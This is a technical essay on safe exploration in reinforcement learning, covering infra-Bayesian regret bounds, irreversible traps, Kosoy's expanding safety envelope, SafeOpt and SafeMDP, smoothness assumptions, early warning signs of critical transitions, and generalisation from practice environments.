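If nothing could have revealed the good button in advance, 1/2 is a fairer benchmark than 1, because a benchmark of 1 compares the agent with one that has information nobody could have obtained. Under the lower benchmark, the agent still has to learn what it safely can. On the panel that lets the agent press again, a hypothesis that does not specify which button is good still has a best guaranteed value close to 1, because trying both buttons loses almost no reward. An agent that never tried them would have large regret.

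The lower benchmark hides losses when the worlds in a set differ in how much the agent can earn. Suppose a hypothesis leaves open whether the agent can earn up to 1 per step or only up to 0.3. The best value the agent can guarantee under this hypothesis is at most 0.3, so an agent that settles for 0.3 in the richer world has no regret. If each world had its own hypothesis, that shortfall would count as regret.

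A designer would therefore want precise hypotheses about everything the agent can safely learn and vague ones about dangers it cannot test. To write down such a class of hypotheses, the designer must know in advance which things are dangerous to test, and the definition of learnability does not provide this information.

### Bounds for repeated choices

The proved regret bounds mostly concern slot-machine problems, known as *bandits*. In the version Kosoy studies, each action has a convex set of distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution, and an adversary picks one distribution from the set in every round. The agent knows the possible hypotheses about how the sets depend on its actions, but not which one is true.

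Her thesis gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Drivers from one neighbourhood take one road to the beach or another to the cinema, and their choice depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, and the adversary chooses how the trips are split between the two roads. The lights on each road also hold up drivers on a third road that crosses both.

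Suppose each light has a 60-second cycle. If the beach road has a red light for 40 seconds and the cinema road for 20, the average waits are 13.3 and 3.3 seconds. In the worst case, all the leisure drivers take the beach road and wait an average of 13.3 seconds. With 30 seconds of red on both roads, they wait an average of 7.5 seconds whichever road they take. To decide how to share the green time, the city therefore has to learn only the total number of leisure trips and the amount of cross traffic, not how the leisure drivers split between the roads.

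For a family of problems in which the constraints are linear in a suitable sense, Kosoy proved that total regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore falls roughly as 1/√N, the same rate as for ordinary bandits. Regret here is measured against the best guaranteed reward, not the best reward that the adversary's actual choices would have allowed. If drivers happen to avoid the beach all year, the city's failure to notice does not count toward its regret.

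Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a broader class of problems and showed roughly when they are learnable at all. For linear bandits, they reduced the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. They also treated robust MDPs, in which each state and action leads to a set of possible distributions over rewards and next states. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the total regret is at most of order

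H · √(S³ · A · T),

again up to logarithmic factors and with rewards suitably normalised. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). To cut the average loss per episode to a tenth, an agent needs about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one.

The lower benchmark, the guaranteed value, seems hard to avoid in this setting. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Regret against the guaranteed value avoids this exponential growth.

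Neither of these results comes with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case, in which the actions and outcomes form balls in ordinary space and linear equations tie the average outcome to the action. Their agent keeps a region of average outcomes that it believes the adversary can produce. The region starts small, so the agent underestimates the adversary and is optimistic about its own actions. It plays the action with the best worst case for a fixed number of rounds and tracks the average outcome. If the average stays inside the region, the reward is about as good as the agent expected. If it falls outside, the agent enlarges the region. The agent needs to do this only a logarithmic number of times, and it never has to learn about things the adversary could do but doesn't.

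This agent runs in polynomial time, and its regret over T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A refined version, also polynomial-time, lowers this bound to order √T, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. It replaces the region's hard boundary with a gradual penalty and updates its beliefs as soon as outcomes differ enough from them, instead of after a fixed number of rounds. But small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. If the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all lists of probabilities that add up to 1) instead of a ball, even finding the best action under a known hypothesis is hard. In other cases, planning with a known hypothesis is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

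### Traps that the benchmark ignores

These bounds apply only where no action can permanently lower the guaranteed value. In a bandit, the sets of possible outcomes are the same in every round, so a mistake doesn't change the best guaranteed reward. In the robust MDPs of Appel and Kosoy, an action can ruin the rest of an episode, but the next episode starts afresh. Kosoy has also proved a learnability result for hypotheses with finitely many hidden states and no resets. It requires a stronger form of recoverability, in which the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, whatever the adversary does.

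The real environment may still contain traps. Appel and Kosoy allow the adversary to react to the whole history. Suppose the true hypothesis is only that each of two levers gives a reward of at least 0.5 on average. The environment might give a reward of 1 per round until the agent first pulls the left lever, and 0.5 per round forever after. Pulling the left lever is a trap because it permanently halves the reward. But the agent that pulls it has no regret, because the hypothesis never guaranteed more than 0.5.

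Only the guaranteed value has to be recoverable, not the actual value. This is a much weaker requirement than recoverability of the world. It can be met even when the environment may turn against the agent, as long as the value cannot fall below some floor. For the catastrophes that motivate the problem, such as death, that floor is close to zero. A hypothesis can include them only if it guarantees almost no value or contains some information about how the agent can avoid them.

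*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists traps separately from the problem that the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. It proposes infra-Bayesianism for the latter problem and other lines of research for traps.

### Too cautious and not cautious enough

An agent that plans for the worst may refuse harmless actions. In the earlier example, an agent earns 0.9 per step with its arm down and could earn 1 with its arm up, unless lifting the arm leads to hell. A Bayesian agent lifts the arm if it gives hell a probability below 0.1. But if a hypothesis merely does not rule out hell, lifting the arm has a worst case of 0, so the policy with the best guaranteed reward never lifts it. An agent following that policy passes up the extra 0.1 per step forever and incurs no regret.

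A narrower set can fix this. If the hypothesis is that the probability of hell is between 0 and 0.05, lifting the arm is worth at least 0.95, so the agent lifts it. If the range extends to 0.2, lifting the arm is worth only 0.8 in the worst case, so the agent keeps it down. The agent's choice now depends on the upper end of the range, as it depended on the prior before, and the designer still has to justify it. The broadest hypothesis, that anything may happen, is certainly true, and a class containing only this hypothesis is learnable. But "anything" includes a world with zero reward whatever the agent does, so every policy learns the class and the guarantee is trivial.

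The theory can also be too permissive, because it lets an agent make mistakes when outcomes are better than its hypotheses predict. For example, suppose the agent that plays Y while the digits alternate loses 10 points for each digit 1, in addition to the 1 point it loses for playing Y. Its hypotheses now specify only a range for the probability of a 1 at each step. An adversary with enough control to keep the digits alternating could instead show a 1 nearly every time.

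| What the adversary does | Average cost per step from the digits | Cost per step from playing Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows 1 at every step | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Alternates 0 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The worst case is therefore a stream of 1s, in which the agent soon stops playing Y. The agent's flaw does not affect this case, so its regret vanishes. If the digits alternate, perhaps because a clock produces them, the agent wastes 1 unit at every step forever. Similarly, an agent that has learned that a stove burns could still touch it after a run of unexplained good luck without violating the guarantee, because its total losses would remain below what it was prepared for.

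Adding one hypothesis to the class removes this particular flaw. The hypothesis is that every second digit, starting with the first, is 0, and it leaves the other digits open. The adversary can then cause an average cost of at most 5 per step through the digits, and tricking the agent into playing Y raises the total to 6. The flawed policy now has a regret of 1 per step, so a low-regret agent can no longer follow it. The hypothesis only has to explain enough of the good luck that the remaining slack is smaller than the cost of the mistake, so it doesn't have to describe the clock in full.

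Hypotheses that describe only part of the world give the theory its best argument that a limited agent could do well in a world it cannot model. Ordinary learning theory requires one hypothesis to be exactly right, but with partial hypotheses a few true regularities may be enough. Nobody has shown which regularities would be enough for the real world. Adding hypotheses of the form "apart from the stove, the average loss per step is at most c", for many values of c, would not easily solve this, because the average must be taken over some period. If the period is fixed at 100 steps, ever longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the limit. If the period grows with the agent's horizon, the hypothesis changes with γ, and the agent may have to spend a large part of its life testing it.

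Many algorithms would probably not touch the stove anyway. An agent that repeatedly picks a plausible hypothesis and follows a reasonable policy for it has no reason to touch the stove unless doing so helps under some plausible hypothesis. But this relies on a property of the algorithm that is not part of the regret bound. A stronger formal requirement has been hard to find, because a rich enough class always contains some hypothesis under which touching the stove has a hidden benefit.

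Experiments so far are small. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state, so none of its actions can have irreversible effects. They report that, in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret is lower than that of classical agents. The agent also chooses the better option in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent not to take a second box.

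The theory is still incomplete for agents that act in a lasting world without resets. Kosoy left the extension from bandits to a persistent state for future work. The robust MDP result covers only episodes, and when Appel and Kosoy published it, whether an efficient algorithm could match its rate was an open question. In a 2018 sketch of a prior for general intelligence, Kosoy did not expect partial hypotheses to be enough, and called for both fuzzy hypotheses and some separate assumption that the world is favourable to the agent.

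## Warning signs that can be observed before a trap

A world with traps may still be learnable if an agent can learn what distinguishes a trap from a safe action by taking only actions it already knows to be safe. People often learn this way. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter, who spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, then puts it back down. The novice tries the other controls while staying low enough to land safely by shutting the helicopter down.

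A warning sign helps only if it means the same thing in every world the agent considers possible. The two-button panel becomes learnable if the button that leads to hell always hums and the agent can listen before it presses. The agent loses one step of reward by listening, so its regret is 1 − γ, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. But if the class also contains a world X′ in which button A leads to heaven and hums, the agent hears A hum both in X′, where it should press A, and in Y, where it should press B. The regrets in these two worlds again add up to at least 1, so the class is unlearnable.

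In a finite MDP, the *safe set* of a hypothesis class H contains the state-action pairs that are not traps in any member of H. The agent takes only these actions and discards the members of H that disagree with what it observes. The safe set then stays the same or grows, and the agent explores again. The assumption is that, whichever member of H is true, this process ends with a safe set that contains a best action for every state the agent can still reach. If transitions are random, the agent never rules out a hypothesis with complete certainty, so it must discard hypotheses at a chosen level of confidence.

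### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy calls this procedure the *expanding safety envelope*. In her version, each hypothesis comes with a list of state-action pairs. Every pair on the list must be safe under that hypothesis, and the list must include, for each state, an action that is optimal at all discount factors close enough to 1. The agent then proceeds in rounds:

1. It marks the pairs that appear on the lists of all remaining hypotheses.
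2. It takes marked actions at random until it settles into a group of states that it keeps revisiting.
3. It learns what the marked actions do in those states and discards the hypotheses that predicted something else.
4. It marks any pairs that now appear on all the remaining lists, and goes back to step 2.

If the agent ever reaches a state with no marked action, the procedure has failed.

Suppose a machine has four levers and the agent considers four worlds possible. Lever 1 gives a reward of 0.5 in all of them and lights a lamp. A trap gives zero reward forever.

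| World | Lamp after lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 | Lever 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Red | Pays 0.5, bell rings | Pays 1 | Trap |
| Q | Red | Pays 0.5, no bell | Trap | Pays 1 |
| R | Green | Trap | Pays 1 | Trap |
| T | Green | Trap | Trap | Pays 1 |

At first, only lever 1 is safe in all four worlds. If the lamp turns red, only worlds P and Q remain possible, and lever 2 is safe in both. The agent learns from the bell whether to pull lever 3 or lever 4 from then on. By then the agent has lost half a reward twice, so its regret is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

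If the lamp turns green, worlds R and T remain possible. Lever 2 is a trap in both, but levers 3 and 4 differ between them. The agent can only keep pulling lever 1, with a regret of 0.5. No other method can get below 0.5 in both worlds, because any gamble on lever 3 gains as much in R as it loses in T.

Kosoy claims that an algorithm can decide, in time polynomial in the number of states and hypotheses, whether the procedure will succeed. Under each hypothesis, the groups of states in which a randomly acting agent can settle do not overlap, so there are at most as many groups as states. She argues that later rounds can be treated as if the same were true, because merging overlapping groups creates no new final outcomes and removes only outcomes that are better than those remaining. The argument is a sketch, but if it is right, the envelope does well on checkability and provides one of the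 efficiently recognisable types of learnable prior that Kosoy was looking for.

When Kosoy proposed the idea, she also left open what regret bounds hold for priors on which the procedure succeeds, and how to choose which hypotheses to drop when it fails. If P, Q and R each have a probability of 0.3 and T has 0.1, dropping T leaves a class on which the procedure succeeds, with a total probability of 0.9. With four hypotheses one can try every combination, but each additional hypothesis doubles the number of combinations. Kosoy speculated that the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim about the limits of efficient approximation, might rule out finding the best combination but still allow finding a nearly best one. An agent that has dropped T will pull lever 3 after a green lamp, and if T is true, it will fall into a trap. She suggested that a good guarantee should then at least require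 the agent to try to avoid any further traps.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets the more modest goal of comparing the agent with the best policy that uses only discoverable safe actions. By this standard, the agent that keeps pulling lever 1 in world R has no regret, because the benchmark has fallen from 1 to 0.5, much as it did when one partly specified hypothesis covered both buttons.

With a rich prior, according to the agenda, an agent can also discover safe actions only approximately. Such a prior includes worlds in which some ordinary action becomes fatal at the millionth step, and safe experience never rules these out. If safety must be exact, the set of safe actions may therefore be empty. One could let the agent take small risks, but according to the agenda, any guarantee of optimality would then probably be computationally intractable. The agenda suggests a guarantee that starts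 only once the agent's beliefs come close to a prior whose safe actions are discoverable.

Kosoy would also apply the envelope to mistakes that cause large but reversible losses. Existing regret bounds often grow with the diameter of the environment, and therefore with the worst possible mistake, even if the agent could easily have foreseen it. She proposes optimism about uncertainty that the agent can resolve with little loss, and pessimism about uncertainty that would take a large loss to resolve. The optimistic agent of Sunehag and Hutter doesn't make this distinction, so it presses a button at once.

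### Learning in layers

In another version of the idea, a sequence of learning algorithms A₀, A₁, A₂, … explores the world, each more powerful than the one before. Kosoy's example is evolution, then humanity, then individual people or small groups. This version assumes that A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀. After A₀ has run for a time T₀, short enough that ε₀T₀ is much less than 1, A₁ takes over with everything A₀ has observed and falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁. The same holds for each later algorithm, so each layer of the world is safe to explore for a learner that has studied the earlier ones.

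The total risk is at most

ε₀T₀ + ε₁T₁ + ε₂T₂ + …

so a small risk in each layer is not enough if there are many layers. If each layer carries an independent risk of 1 per cent, the chance of falling into a trap is about 10 per cent over 10 layers and 63 per cent over 100. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with every layer, the total stays below 2 per cent however many layers there are. More powerful learners can do more damage, so the knowledge they inherit has to reduce the risk faster than their power increases it.

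The critic who had called Kosoy's optimistic prior a hack replied that no one can fully explore the current layer, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that she meant the opposite. In the environments she wanted to describe, knowledge from earlier layers is enough to recognise a trap before anyone reaches it.

This answer makes the assumption clearer but leaves open what the knowledge consists of. Kosoy also considered requiring that an agent be able to work out the whole environment by studying the part it can move around freely at the start. She noted that this condition covers a very broad class of approximately learnable priors and gives no way to choose among them. A more informative assumption has to specify the warning sign and how it relates to the danger.

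### A safety margin that cannot fall too fast

Suppose an agent moves along a line and can measure a safety margin m(x) at its current position x. The margin is negative in a trap and falls by at most 1 per step. If the agent measures a margin of 3 at position 0, the margin at position 1 is at least 2, at position 2 at least 1, and at position 3 at least 0. The agent has therefore certified positions up to 3 without visiting them. In general, if the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, measuring m(x) certifies every position x′ for which

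m(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0.

The agent walks to position 3 and measures again. If the margin there is 2, it can go on to position 5. If it is only 0.4, the margin at position 4 could be as low as −0.6, so the agent has to stop. An agent that could take shorter steps, of 0.1, could go on to 3.4 and measure again there, much as the pilot raises the helicopter a little at a time.

How far the agent can see ahead depends on the assumed limit.

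| Assumed limit on the fall per step | Farthest whole position certified by a margin of 3 at position 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |
| None | 0 |

Without a limit on the slope, the agent cannot certify that any position beyond its starting point is safe. Whatever margins it has measured so far, the next position could be either safe or a trap, so the agent faces the same problem as at the two-button panel.

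A limit that is too low is worse, because the agent may not discover the error until it is in a trap. For example, readings of 3, 2.8 and 2.6 at positions 0, 1 and 2 are consistent with a limit of 1, so position 4 appears safe. If the true margin at position 3 is −1, the agent enters a trap there without having seen anything unusual.

Even a correct limit on the slope does not guarantee that regret vanishes. Suppose the margin is 0.4 at position 3 and 0.1 from position 4 onwards, and that positions up to 3 give a reward of 0.5 per step while position 10 gives 1. The whole path is safe, but an agent that moves in whole steps cannot certify position 4, so it loses 0.5 per step forever. The slope condition therefore guarantees safety, but it guarantees low regret only relative to the best position the agent can reach by certified steps.

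### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this rule into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the option with the highest reward, such as a setting for a medical device, and must never try one whose true reward is below a threshold h. It has to start with at least one option already known to be safe.

Measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every option an estimated reward and a range of error, on the assumption that similar options have similar rewards. It certifies an option x′ if some certified option x satisfies

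ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is the lower end of the range for x and d(x, x′) measures how different the two options are. The algorithm then looks at certified options of two kinds: those that might be the best, and those whose measurement might certify new ones. It tries whichever has the widest range of error. The second kind matters because an algorithm that only pursues high rewards may never test the mediocre options at the edge of the safe set, and so may never find out what lies beyond them.

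Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe options and, after finitely many rounds, finds one within ε of the best reachable reward. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of rounds. The designer chooses δ and ε, but the proof requires correct bounds on the slope and on a second measure of smoothness.

SafeOpt was tested on random functions, on ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, and on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. In the film test, it had to avoid films that the viewer would rate below the average of all ratings. In the two tests on real data, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule quickly made them. These tests used recorded data, and disliking a film is not an irreversible loss. The setting also has no states, so an ordinary mistake does not change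 which options are available later.

### Finding a way back

In an MDP, there may be no safe route to a safe state, or no safe route out of it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two requirements to the slope rule. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if the slope rule certifies it, a certified route leads there, and another certified route leads back to the states it already knew to be safe. The paper proves that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything reachable under these rules, up to a chosen accuracy, without ever violating the safety threshold. The agent has to know in advance which state each action leads to, so only the safety of the states is unknown.

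SafeMDP was tested on a simulated rover, using a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a stricter limit of 25. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version that did not check whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action. A third version followed all the safety rules but did not look for measurements that would enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

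The rover's error ranges were narrower than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues set their width with a fixed multiplier of 2, which aims for safety in each round separately instead of over the whole run. They explain that guaranteeing safety over the whole run makes the agent very cautious, because every step beyond the known safe set uses up some of its allowance for failure.

Moldovan and Abbeel had earlier defined safety as the ability to return. In their approach, someone may recall the agent at a random time, and a policy is safe at level δ if the agent can then return home with probability at least δ. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard. This is consistent with Kosoy's claim about the envelope, because her algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of hypotheses, while the hardness proof uses a belief about many yes-or-no facts, which covers exponentially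 many worlds. To get an efficient algorithm, Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter requirement that is easy to compute, which keeps the agent safe but may rule out some exploration that the original would have allowed.

They also simulated a Mars rover for 15,000 steps on a 2 by 1 kilometre map. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell, measured by entropy.

| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
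|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the other rovers, those that took more risk learned more. No policy could guarantee a return.

In one of their examples, which resembles the two-button panel, an agent can go to a place from which only one of two routes leads home, but it does not know which. Going there is unsafe even though a way back exists in both possible worlds, because the agent would have to guess the route. Safety therefore requires a single return policy that works with high enough probability, given what the agent knows.

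Another example is an objection to using safe sets at all. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the agent each time. An agent that must survive with a probability of at least 0.8 can take it 22 times but not 23, so the action is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that only whole policies can be safe. Kosoy's stricter lists avoid this difficulty. If the agent has a harmless alternative, an action with a 1 per cent chance of permanent ruin is a trap and can never be on a list.

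In another respect, her lists are more permissive than a rule that the agent must always be able to go home. Under her lists, an agent that knows it is in world X may press button A, which is irreversible but not a trap. The rule forbids this because it prevents the agent from getting stuck anywhere, including in good places.

### Where the smoothness limit comes from

The guarantees for SafeOpt and SafeMDP both require a known bound on the smoothness norm, a number that grows as the safety function becomes more irregular. This bound determines how wide the error ranges must be. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb instead of the range the theory requires. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function under each of three settings, the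 last two of which allowed a 1 per cent chance of failure.

| How SafeOpt sets its range of error | Runs that broke the safety limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2, a common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Theoretical range with the true norm | 0 |
| Theoretical range with a norm set too low | 1,338 |

The theory works when its assumption is true, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a bound on the norm from realistic knowledge, except in trivial cases. Choosing a very high bound instead may make the ranges too wide for the agent to certify anything new. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they rely on such a bound.

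Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant called LoSBO that bases safety only on a limit L on the slope and a limit E on the measurement error. After a reading y at x, it certifies x′ if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

If both limits are correct, every option the algorithm tries is certain to be safe, whatever the statistical model predicts. With E = 0.5, a reading of 3 on the line certifies whole-number positions up to 2 instead of 3. Engineers can often say how fast a physical quantity can change, so this assumption is easier to judge than a bound on an abstract norm. But there is no proof that the variant will explore everything it safely could.

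Someone still has to supply L. An agent could try to estimate it from data, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that the agent has to collect that data by trying options, which must already be safe. Measurements inside the safe set also can't reveal a sharp drop outside it unless the two regions have something in common.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the smoothness norm from data. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, computes the norm of each, and uses one of the largest as its bound. By their formula, about 660 random functions are enough to be 99 per cent confident that the bound has at least a 99 per cent chance of being high enough. They used the algorithm to tune controllers in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

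The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions, so the true function must be typical of those the computer generates. If real safety functions have rare cliffs and the random ones do not, the estimated norm will be too low, and the agent will have no safe way to discover the error. Tokmak and colleagues have replaced a number that nobody knows with an assumption about typical functions, which may be more plausible but still concerns places the agent has not visited.

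### Whether real dangers give signs

A slope limit is plausible for terrain, temperature or the dose of a drug, but less so for systems that can collapse suddenly, such as a lake whose clear water turns murky. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and other researchers have looked for signs that precede these *critical transitions* in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. The sign they have studied most is *critical slowing down*, in which a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

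A simple model shows why. Let the state x of a system change at the rate

a − x²,

plus small random shocks. When a is positive, the system rests at √a. If a shock pushes it below −√a, it runs away and does not come back. As a falls towards zero, the two points move together, and below zero there is no resting point at all. Near the resting point, disturbances die out at a rate of 2√a, so recovery slows as a shrinks. Successive measurements then resemble each other more, and the fluctuations become larger.

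| Value of a | Recovery rate | Correlation between readings one time unit apart | Variance, relative to a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 10 |

An observer can see these changes even though the average state gives little hint of a collapse. But with 50 readings at each stage, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.13 or 0.14, so chance alone could easily produce the early rise from 0.14 to 0.37. The change is obvious by the time the correlation reaches 0.82, but a is then very close to zero.

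False alarms are a problem because transitions are rare. Suppose a transition follows 1 per cent of periods, and a test detects 80 per cent of coming transitions but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other periods. In 1,000 periods, the test correctly warns of 8 of the 10 transitions and raises 99 false alarms, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms are real. Correlation can also rise for harmless reasons, such as outside disturbances changing more slowly. An agent that retreats at every alarm gives up many safe opportunities, but it loses the test's protection if it learns to ignore alarms.

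Some transitions give no warning. At a = 1, the system rests at 1 and its point of no return is −1. One sudden downward shock of more than 2 pushes it past that point, although its recovery rate was normal until then. The system also collapses without warning if a drops from 1 to well below zero between two readings and stays there. Slower recovery is a warning sign only for collapses that approach gradually, in systems whose shocks are small compared with the distance to the point of no return.

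Whether an agent can use such signs therefore depends partly on how it acts. If its own actions lower a, the agent can lower a in small steps, wait for enough readings after each step, and turn back when recovery slows. An agent whose smallest available action takes a from 1 to below zero cannot take any readings in between.

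## Rules shared between environments

Someone who has scalded a finger under a hot tap has good reason not to climb into a vat of boiling water. The same rule applies to both, so a minor burn from the tap shows that climbing into the vat would be fatal. In a world with such shared rules, an agent could learn about dangers that it cannot approach in small steps.

With shared rules, an agent also may not need to know in advance what a warning sign means. A humming button did not help an agent that did not know whether humming meant heaven or hell. But if humming means the same thing on every panel, and one panel lets the agent press again, the agent can learn the meaning there.

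### The shared-rule condition

Write z(s, a) for the features of an action a in state s that the agent can observe before acting, such as the colour of a door. The *shared-rule condition* requires three things:

1. In each environment, some rule f determines from the features z(s, a) alone whether an action is harmful. The agent does not know f, but it knows a set F of rules that contains f.
2. The agent can recognise a practice region, where a harmful action costs only a limited number of steps. Outside this region, the harmful actions are exactly the traps.
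3. If two rules in F agree on every action in the practice region, they also agree on every action outside it.

The practice region can be a separate environment, such as a simulator, or a recoverable part of the environment with the traps. The agent tries actions there until all the rules it hasn't ruled out agree on what is harmful, then leaves and avoids it. It still has to learn where the rewards are, but it can do so without risking a trap.

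### A street of coloured doors

In one example, each building on a street has a red door and a green door, and the same colour is harmful in every building. In the practice building, the harmful door drops the agent into a pit, which delays it by 10 steps. In any other building, the harmful door leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever, and the other door leads to a reward of 1 forever.

In the practice building, the agent can open the red door and see whether it falls. Either way, it learns which door to take elsewhere. Its regret is at most 1 − γ¹⁰, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Without the practice building, the problem would be the same as the two-button panel.

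Practice is even more valuable when there are more colours. With 20 colours, each either harmful or harmless, there are over a million possible rules. The agent can still identify the right one by trying each colour once, which takes at most 200 steps and reduces the value it achieves by less than 0.02 at γ = 0.9999.

Suppose the practice building has no violet door, so the agent learns nothing about violet doors. This does not matter if every other building has an equally good door in a colour the agent has tested. But if a building's only good door is violet, the agent faces the same problem it had at the panel.

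Practice may also give unreliable evidence. If the harmful door opens the pit only 30 per cent of the time, one safe passage proves little, but 13 safe passages in a row through that door would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. The number of trials needed grows only logarithmically as the acceptable chance of error shrinks. As an agent's horizon grows, both its remaining risk and the share of its life it spends on practice can therefore shrink towards zero.

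### Twins

We now add a *twin* for each of these worlds. The twin is identical in the practice building, but the two doors' roles are swapped everywhere else. For example, the world where red is harmful everywhere gets a twin where red is harmful in the practice building and green is harmful in all the others.

Practice cannot distinguish a world from its twin, so the agent must behave the same way in both until it has opened a door outside. Suppose it leaves the practice building at step T and then opens the red door with probability p. If the practice building pays s per step, the agent's value in the world where red is harmful everywhere is at most

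(1 − γᵀ)·s + γᵀ·(1 − p).

In the twin, p replaces 1 − p. The two values add up to at most 2(1 − γᵀ)·s + γᵀ, which is at most 1 when s ≤ 1/2. The best policy in either world leaves at once and earns 1. The two regrets therefore add up to at least 1, so the larger is at least 1/2 at every discount factor.

| Worlds in the class | What a fall through the red practice door implies | Worst-case regret in the long-horizon limit |
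|---|---|---|
| The same colour is harmful everywhere | Red is harmful elsewhere | 0 |
| The harmful colour elsewhere is always the opposite one | Green is harmful elsewhere | 0 |
| Both kinds of world | Nothing about other buildings | At least 1/2 |

The middle row shows that the practice building need not resemble the others, as long as the agent knows beforehand how it is related to them. The agent cannot learn this relation through practice, because a twin can agree with any number of practice buildings. The underlying assumption is therefore that the class contains no twins.

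A preference for simple worlds gives some support to this assumption. Describing the twin requires an extra clause, "except in the practice building", whereas neither world at the two-button panel was clearly simpler than the other. But giving the twin a low weight lowers only the average regret, because an agent in the twin world still enters hell after practising.

Another way to exclude twins is to assume that the practice buildings are a random sample of all buildings. A complete reversal elsewhere would then show up quickly in practice, but rare exceptions might not. As with a trap-free record, an agent that finds no exception in 1,000 practice buildings cannot rule out a rate of about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an agent that then visits 1,000 deadly buildings has a 95 per cent chance of meeting an exception. Practice places are also rarely a random sample. People choose them because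 mistakes there do little harm, so they differ systematically from the places where mistakes are fatal.

### Twins in ordinary training

Twins can arise without anyone designing them. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. If a vase later appears on the counter, the robot can't tell from its training whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Training with vases would settle this case, but not others like it.

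In experiments with the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end during training. According to Plaut, a trained agent collects the coin about 95 per cent of the time. When experimenters move the coin to a random place, the agent ignores it and runs to the right-hand wall. Getting the coin and going to the wall required the same behaviour on every training level, so the agent had no way to tell which was the goal. It still jumps over gaps and avoids enemies, because the training levels showed what those do.

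The consequences can be worse outside a game. Plaut also cites an official investigation of a 2018 collision in Arizona between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The investigation found that the collision happened partly because the car could not identify a pedestrian crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

### Hierarchies and learning how to learn

If twins are the obstacle, we need a reason to think that the real world has no harmful ones. In 2018 Kosoy looked for such a reason in hierarchies. The world is complicated, but it seems to have layers that we can study separately. For example, physicists learned how everyday objects behave without knowing string theory.

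She described hierarchies of time, space and information. In a hierarchy of time, fast processes run inside slow ones, so on the slow scale one can treat a fast process as if it had already settled into its long-run average behaviour. An agent can repeat an experiment on the fast process many times while the slow one hardly changes. For space, she proposed a *cellular decision process*, an MDP built like a grid of cells, and hoped to analyse it with renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe a system at increasingly coarse scales. If all the cells follow the same local rule, an agent can learn from an accident in one cell what would happen in the others.

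A hierarchy of information sorts hypotheses about the environment into nested classes. The agent first learns which broad class its environment belongs to, then which narrower class, and so on until it identifies the environment. Kosoy presents this as a formal version of "learning how to learn", a familiar idea for reducing the experience an agent needs.

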